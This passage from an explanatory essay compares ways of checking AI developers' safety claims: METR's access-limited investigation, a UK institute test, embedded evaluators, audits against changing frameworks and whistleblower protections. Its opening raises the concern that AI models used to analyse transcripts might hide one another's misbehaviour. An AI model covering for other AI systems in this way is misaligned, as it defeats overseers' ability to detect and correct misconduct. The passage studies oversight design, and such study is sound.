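METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. The July team had transcripts and some of the staff's time. Critics objected that it couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, and that it had used one of the models involved to help analyse the transcripts. If such models hid one another's misbehaviour, that method could fail in the most serious cases.

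### A test by a government institute

For its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute ran the pre-release model itself and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. Investigators who have only transcripts can't do this. But such a test doesn't show how OpenAI uses the model internally.

The report appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra, although the system card had included other findings from the institute on release day. It is not widely known how long the institute had the model or whether OpenAI could review the report before publication. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so, like METR, it depends on the developer's cooperation.

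### The pledges to embed evaluators

Permanent access might solve some of these problems. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators from outside bodies, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

No finding by an embedded evaluator at either company has become widely known, so outsiders can so far judge only the idea. An evaluator already embedded in July could have read the agents' messages as they appeared, instead of waiting more than two weeks for an invitation. But a permanent post makes the evaluator more dependent on the company's goodwill. Before relying on an embedded evaluator's findings, readers would need to know who can end the arrangement, which models and records it covers, and whether the evaluator can publish a finding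 or take it to a regulator without the company's consent.

### Which rules an auditor applies

An auditor examines a company's internal records and gives an opinion on whether the company followed its rules. SB 53 makes large developers describe their use of outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted the idea of an external auditor in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

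An auditor's opinion depends on which version of the rules the auditor uses. In 2026, for example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied for the first 54 days, and by 8 July the company had replaced the policy five times, ending with version 3.4. An auditor who reviewed the year's conduct in December using version 3.4 from the website would be judging the first 188 days by a text that didn't yet exist. As Zhu points out, such an auditor would also accept every silent change as the new baseline.

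This problem is likely to recur under Illinois' annual cycle, because a company's rules will often go through several versions in a year. An auditor could handle it by listing the company's main decisions with their dates and testing each against the rules then in force. That can be difficult when a decision falls close to a change of version. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days after version 3.3 took effect, and Anthropic's staff probably did most of the assessment under version 3.2, so the auditor should report the result under both.

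California's register covers who the auditors are, not which text they apply. The state could require auditors, as a condition of registration, to name the versions tested in every opinion. Under the White House accord, the company and its auditor can presumably choose the text together, and nobody could force them to disclose which one they used.

A company may also have two frameworks in force at once. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. In the framework, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53.

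OpenAI published a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier for loss of control under the Frontier Governance Framework. It may have assigned one internally without publishing it. A watchdog with only the public documents can't find that out, but an auditor could ask for the records.

Even a perfect audit of this kind shows only that a company kept its own rules, however undemanding they are.

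### Employees who can correct the record

Employees don't need a developer's invitation to check its disclosures, and they may know about things that no outsider would think to ask about. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, a June 2024 article by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, gives an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an early form of GPT-4 in India in 2022, without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

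Nobody could have found this in an archive, because neither company had published anything about the tests. Kokotajlo was free to talk partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that SB 53 now protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't stop these employees from reporting that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, and it can't punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating.

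The definition leaves out many people who might notice a false disclosure. An engineer who knows that the company released a different checkpoint from the one it tested, or the person who writes the changelog, may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. But an unannounced change to a framework isn't necessarily unlawful, particularly if the company later publishes a justification that meets the 30-day rule.

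SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, so it doesn't cover reports to a newspaper. Kokotajlo would probably not be protected, because he had left OpenAI and spoke to a journalist. A protected report may therefore lead to an investigation without correcting what the public believes.

An insider's account is also limited evidence. One employee sees only part of a company, may misunderstand a decision made elsewhere and may have a grievance. Microsoft's confirmation settled the dispute over Bing. Without it, readers would have had to choose between two conflicting statements.

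### Independence and access compared

| Check | What it can examine | Who can limit it | A false claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Published text | The developer, by hiding or withdrawing a page | "We have never changed this rule" |
| Independent evaluator | Models or logs that the developer supplies | The developer, through the scope, the dates and sometimes the wording | "The model can't do this" |
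| Audit | Internal records | Whoever defines the audit and chooses the auditor | "We followed our framework" |
| Employee | Whatever the job reveals | The developer, through contracts and pressure, within the law | "The safety board approved this test" |

The checks also depend on one another. In the invented example, the company raised its virology threshold and halved the number of attempts two days before a release, so that it no longer had to delay a model that scored 64% with two attempts. Suppose it also announces that its rules haven't materially changed.

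An archivist with the old text could disprove the statement about the rules, but wouldn't know about the 64%. An evaluator could measure the 64%, but without the old text that figure would look like the result of an unofficial test. An auditor with the old and new texts and the board's minutes could establish that the company had avoided a delay, while an auditor with only the new text would pass the company. An employee might know whether the board had seen the 64% before it voted.

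The archive is the most independent of the four because it relies on the developer for so little, and it can be used to check claims about published wording without further access. But independence alone doesn't determine how useful the other checks are. METR's investigation was restricted and OpenAI could edit the result, yet outsiders learned things from it that they couldn't have found by reading web pages.

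Some of the loss of independence is also avoidable. A regulator, rather than the company, could set the dates and scope of an investigation. A neutral person could decide disputes about redactions, and the evaluator could always publish its terms, as METR did. Developers would probably be less willing to accept these conditions than to invite an evaluator privately, so the law may have to require them after serious incidents.
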